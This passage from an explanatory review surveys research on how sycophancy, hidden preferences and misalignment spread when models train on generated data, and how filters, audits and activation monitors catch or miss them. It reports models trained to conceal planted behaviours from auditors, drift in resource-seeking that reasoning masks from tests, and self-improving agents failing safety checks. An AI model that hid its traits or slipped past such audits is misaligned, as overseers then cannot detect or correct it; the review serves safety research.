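Filtering can reduce the behaviour even less if the effect levels off as data accumulate. In the team's experiments on random samples, sycophancy rose with the number of pairs, and about 75,000 were enough to match the released DPO model. Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy, but they didn't test this. The 75,000 pairs also all came from the two Qwen teachers, whose data had the stronger effect, so discarding 70% of the full dataset at random might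 reduce sycophancy somewhat.

When a filter can't tell bad examples from good ones, it can still remove examples according to which model wrote them. Twenty models wrote OLMo 2's preference data, and Xiao and Aranguri reduced the harmful behaviour by 84% when they removed everything written by the four worst. Removing individual pairs reduced it less. In OLMo 3, too, sycophancy depended heavily on which teacher models wrote the pairs. Recording which model wrote each example may therefore be more useful than scoring its content. This kind of filtering isn't possible in a loop where one model writes all the data.

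### Habits the model already had

A filter can fail because the data are diffuse, and Rosser and Lee's main experiment suggests another reason. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples of its own SFT data and chose seven behaviours that appeared or increased, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest for a behaviour and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

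Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model use such phrasing less. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't change how often the model used bold. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that OLMo 3 had already learned to act as an assistant before this stage, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out that character with all its habits. Refusal was the exception, since coding data didn't produce it and filtering reduced it. The experiment used a low-compute LoRA version of the real training stage and 1% of its data, so filtering might have more effect in a full run. If the explanation is right, though, no filter on a loop's generated data will remove a habit that the base model already has at the start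 of every round.

### Signals inside the examples

A signal spread over many examples may still be concentrated in a few tokens within each one. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) compared removing whole number sequences with masking single tokens, which the student still reads but isn't trained to produce. They used three models, three favourite animals for each, and ten training runs per result.

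The results varied widely by animal and model. With a Qwen teacher that preferred dogs, the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to pass on the full preference, as were the top 30% of whole sequences. EK-FAC separated the data much less cleanly when the preferred animal was the elephant. Ranking whole sequences worked fairly well on Qwen, poorly on Llama and hardly at all on OLMo 3, except for dogs.

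Masking tokens was more dependable. Weckbecker and colleagues trained students on the top and bottom tenths of each method's ranking and scored the method by the gap between them. A score of 1 equals the gap between a normally trained student and the base model. EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 on tokens, and the divergence tokens described earlier usually did better.

Both methods require a developer to know a good deal already. Finding divergence tokens takes several comparison teachers with other traits. EK-FAC needs a model that already has the trait and sample answers that display it. A developer who had those could test for the preference directly, so the methods would mainly help with cleaning the data after a positive test.

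### Do correct answers carry traits?

Checking final answers removes errors, but correct reasoning can still pass on a preference, as Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They prompted teacher models to favour an animal and had them solve school maths problems. They then discarded wrong answers and any mention of the animal, and trained student models on the rest. The probability that a student named the animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models, while it fell slightly for control students. The rise was 13.3 points for Google's Gemma-3-4B and about one point or less for each of the others, and it was statistically unclear for two of them.

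Paraphrasing the data often failed to stop the transfer, but this was a fairly weak test, because Yanagisawa and colleagues describe paraphrasing the prompts, which leaves the teacher's text unchanged. They had more success when they penalised the student during training for departing from the base model's predictions, most heavily in the first pass over the data. This cut the average rise to 0.9 points and kept nearly all of the maths improvement (22.2 points instead of 23.0), although Llama-3-8B lost 7 points of its gain.

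### Human data and verification

The standard defences against model collapse aim to preserve accuracy and diversity. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the training data each round with adding to it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), they found that language models and image generators avoid collapse when trained on the original human data and every later batch.

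A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates one average from *N* observations and then generates the next *N*, and each batch adds an independent error with variance σ²/*N*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after *k* batches the variance is *k*σ²/*N*. If the batches accumulate, the *k*th batch makes up only 1/*k* of the data, so its error counts for 1/*k* as much. The total variance is

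(σ²/*N*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/*N*, however long the loop runs.

Accumulation therefore works very well against random drift, but it only slows the effect of a steady preference. In the earlier example, a filter multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 each round and the trait starts at 10%. With replacement and perfect copying, it reaches 86.5% after ten rounds. If the filtered batches instead accumulate alongside an equally large human batch, and each model copies the rate in the whole set, the trait reaches 21%. The old data greatly slow the growth, but the trait keeps spreading because each new batch is more flattering than the data its model trained on.

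Verification means checking generated data against something outside the model, such as an answer key. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that this can prevent collapse too. But according to Sumit and colleagues, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi et al., 2025) shows that the gains come early and then level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

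Training on filtered answers can raise accuracy to a plateau, or raise it at first and then lower it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and rejects three quarters of the wrong ones. The remaining wrong answers contain a mistake it can't detect, so it always accepts them. Training on the accepted answers raises accuracy to 86%, and further rounds add nothing. If the verifier also rejects one right answer in ten, accuracy reaches 84% after one round and then declines, to 68% after ten, because each round removes some right answers but none with the undetected mistake. A verifier that slightly prefers flattering answers would strengthen flattery in the same way.

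Some methods use no outside check and keep the answers the model is most confident about. Shi Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that this kind of selection prevents collapse in the setting they analysed, while Qiao and colleagues found in 2026 that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data are biased. Both results can hold if selecting by confidence helps only when the more confident answers are also better. Stock phrases are easy to predict, so a model may well be most confident in its most formulaic answers. If 10% of answers are flattering, and a filter keeps half of all answers but 70% of the flattering ones, then 14% of the remaining answers are flattering after one round.

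Almost none of this work measured traits. Sumit and colleagues point out that the studies behind these remedies measured collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) evaluates verified data by prediction error. The main exceptions are Sumit and colleagues' tests of confidence and Holistic AI's experiments with GPT-2. In the GPT-2 experiments, human-written articles limited a political leaning if the articles were balanced, but not if they leaned the same way. Human data probably limits a trait only to the extent that the people who wrote the data lack it.

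The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, human readers, model judges | Overt examples, up to 97% of them | Traits in number sequences | Rosser and Lee; Cloud and colleagues |
| Prompt recovery (SALVE) | Unnamed traits that came from a prompt | Many traits that came from steering | *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* |
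| Comparing weight changes | Unnamed traits that every dataset passes on | Traits that pass unevenly | Egan and colleagues |
| Persona vectors | Harmful data similar to the test questions | Harm in unrelated material, such as wrong maths | Kowal and colleagues |
| Probe-based attribution | Mislabelled pairs that show the behaviour | Diffuse sycophancy | Goodfire; Blank and colleagues |
| Gradient-based attribution | Some tokens that carry a hidden preference | Others, depending on model and animal | Weckbecker and colleagues |
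| Correctness checks | Wrong answers | Preferences carried by right answers | Yanagisawa and colleagues |
| Accumulated or human data | Collapse and random drift | Steady selection, leanings in the human data | Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Holistic AI |
| Selection by confidence | Collapse, in the setting of one proof | Biases the model is sure of | Fu and colleagues; Qiao and colleagues |

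## What does testing the trained model catch?

A developer can test each new model before it generates the next round of training data, instead of screening the data itself. If the developer knows which trait to look for, a careful test can detect fairly small changes. Finding a trait that nobody suspects is much harder, and current tools miss many traits that researchers have planted.

### The same questions for every generation

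The basic method is to ask every generation the same questions and compare its answers with the base model's. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss gradual growth. If a test can only detect changes of 8 points or more and a trait grows by 2 points per round, none of those comparisons will detect the growth, even though the trait is 8 points above the base by the fourth round.

Small changes require a lot of answers. Suppose the base model flatters in 10% of its answers, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if a later generation reaches 15%. With the usual 5% significance level, the change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For *n* independent answers from each model, the standard error is

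√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/*n*) = √(0.2175/*n*).

Setting 2.8 times this equal to 0.05 gives an *n* of about 680. Detecting a rise to only 12% would take about 3,800 answers from each model.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions draw out a trait more than others and pairing removes that variation. Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how precise such a test is. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task required. Every model answered the full set twice, and its two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, which was noise because the model had not changed. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models'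 answers and little from the model that scored them, so adding questions would help more than finding a better scoring model.

With these 30 questions, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect ranged from about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the safe answer to about 11 points in one whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A developer who tests many generations also needs a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

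The sycophancy tests have already shown that each trait needs its own score. Yang and colleagues also ran those tests on the pretrained models, before any SFT, and two measures again moved in opposite directions. Between pretraining and the end of SFT, OLMo 3's social validation score rose from 52.9% to 83.9%, while the rate at which it gave up correct answers under pushback fell from 78.4% to 60.5%. Part of the rise in social validation may come from a difference in prompt format, since the pretrained models received plain text prompts and the later ones received chat prompts.

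### Drift that appears only in some settings

The later models in the owl chains never mentioned owls when researchers removed the default system prompt, so a developer should test with several system prompts. Kaplan found that a model's reasoning setting can matter just as much. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Comparing the results with a model trained on correct answers to the same questions separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. For self-training, the equivalent control is a model trained for the same number of rounds on human text, as in Liu's study of style.

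The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model gave the safe answer to the questions about resources and access.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model seemed unchanged when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. The gap was similar on new medical questions, where the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of it, so the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect.

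Operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money, so a model could pass its tests in one setting and run in another. If a model writes training data with reasoning off, more of the drift will presumably appear in the text that trains its successor. This is a guess, because Kaplan tested two small models and did not run a loop in which models train on their own output.

### Measuring a known trait inside the model

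Persona vectors, which researchers use to screen training data, can also track how a model changes as it trains. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They computed a direction for each trait from the average difference in the starting model's activations between system prompts that encouraged the trait and system prompts that discouraged it. At each checkpoint, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and, as with the owl probe, measured how far the model had moved from its starting point along each direction. They then used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, and flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%.

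The monitor worked well on three fine-tuning datasets that the researchers had not used to develop it. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were above the 6% threshold. The monitor missed 1.8% of these and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm by the time the model's answers crossed the threshold.

To reach this accuracy, the researchers had to choose the traits in advance and use 48 earlier training runs for which they had already measured misalignment from the models' answers. Harmless training can also shift the activations. In Llama and Gemma, training on maths problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for longer training or a different training method, which is a drawback for a loop that keeps adding rounds.

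Reusing the starting model's directions is probably reasonable when the loop begins after pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions change during pretraining and then stabilise.

Kaplan applied the same activation measurements to the medical models. The measurements shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, even where the answers given after reasoning did not change. But both the measurements and the answers that revealed the drift were taken with reasoning off, so a behavioural test in that setting would have caught it too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes a study by Gurnee and colleagues that gives more direct evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree. The study detected a fine-tuned trait in a model's activations on prompts where its behaviour showed no sign of the trait. A developer could therefore treat a shift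 in activations as a reason to test behaviour more widely, without assuming that users will ever see the trait.

### Looking for a trait nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for can start by checking what training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then used the model to translate this difference into words, and added a scaled-up version of it to the activations while the model wrote. One of their models had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Its translated words included "cat" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista with the difference added, it wrote about cat coffee.

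The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the models from before and after fine-tuning. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method needs only the model before and after training, both of which a developer running a self-training loop has. It doesn't need a description of the trait or any training data.

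However, the traces were strong because the training data were narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the false facts that some of the models had been trained on. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. A loop that trains a model on answers to thousands of varied questions is closer to chat training, so the method would probably find less in that model. Also, only one of the 33 models tested had a trait acquired through unrelated data.

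The same kind of comparison is less useful on the data alone. Hadley and Gultepe fed an unmodified model 512 number sequences from a teacher with a hidden animal preference and 512 ordinary ones, and found no sign of the preferred animal in the difference between the model's activations on the two sets. The gradients sometimes partly revealed the preference, but the researchers think they would probably have missed even that if they hadn't known the right direction beforehand.

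Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that only some hidden traits are easy to discover after training. In one set of experiments, a teacher model favoured one word, such as a brand name. A student model learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, with that word left out of the training signal. The student still came to favour the word, giving brand names an average probability of 0.40 on new prompts. The preference passed through other words whose output weights in the model resembled those of the missing word.

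An auditor can find such a word without knowing it in advance by checking which word's probability has risen most unusually compared with students that have no hidden trait. This scan had an AUROC above 0.99 in two model families. The favoured word was always among the five most suspicious in the main test, but only 80% of the time in a larger test.

The scan did not work for sycophancy. Madl trained a student on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities, leaving out words of agreement and correction such as "yes" and "wrong", and the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. The scan showed that the student was unusual, but no single word revealed how, and removing the flagged words from the model's output weights did not reduce the sycophancy. The training prompts did contain users' factual claims, so this trait did not pass through unrelated data. An auditor who suspected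 sycophancy could also have found it with a simple behavioural test, by comparing how much the student agreed with false claims and with true ones, which is how Madl measured it.

### Audits of planted traits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of open-ended auditing. It used 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

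| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated safety audit | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without this help, the agent did no better with the same techniques than with ordinary chat. Tools that examine the model's activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, possibly because Sheshadri and colleagues tested other internal tools, none of which compared the model with its untrained version.

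Ordinary conversation revealed behaviours that show up in most answers, such as flattery. It rarely revealed that one model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, a behaviour that appeared only with those users. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

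Agents sometimes reached the wrong answer despite good evidence. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though the transcript summaries described it plainly.

Success also depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The average success rate was 51% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The lower figure may be more relevant because example conversations are closer to what a self-training loop uses, but a loop that strengthens a trait by accident does not normally train the model to conceal it. The scores also don't measure how often the agent would suspect a model with no planted behaviour, because it was not penalised for wrong guesses.

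### Did self-training cause the failure?

A failed test does not prove that self-training caused the failure, since the original model might have failed too. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by pairing each self-improving agent with a copy that could not change itself. The agents acted as personal assistants and improved by rewriting their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, while their weights stayed the same.

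After a search for tasks that would expose harmful updates, the self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged agents failed none. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the search looked for tests that the unchanged agent passed. A more informative comparison includes every version of the tasks tried during the search. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 times (24%).

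The paired results show that many of these failures could have other causes. Both agents failed in 591 cases, so more than half of the self-improving agents' failures also occurred without any updates. Only the self-improving agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one in 242. Those two numbers would have been about equal if the updates had made no difference, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Still, the 242 cases show that one agent can fail where the other succeeds for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

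The failure rates are little evidence about training on generated text, but a developer can reuse the paired design by running the same prompts several times on both the base model and the latest generation, then counting how often only one of them fails. Tracing a failure to a particular update is harder because, as Das and colleagues point out, it would require a second agent that lacks only that update. A developer could create that agent by deleting an entry if the update was to an assistant's memory, but would usually have to retrain the model without the suspected data if the update changed the weights.

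### OpenAI's goblins

Developers rarely publish accounts of tracing a quirk to reused model output. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, while checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. No standard evaluation had flagged the habit, and the increase did not seem especially worrying at the time.

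A few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Two thirds of the goblin mentions came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Mentions were therefore almost 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward designed to encourage this personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

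The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers then became SFT data. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples of these words. This matches selection followed by reuse, but OpenAI does not report an experiment that separates the two, so it isn't clear how much of the growth came from the reused text.

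OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblin mentions.
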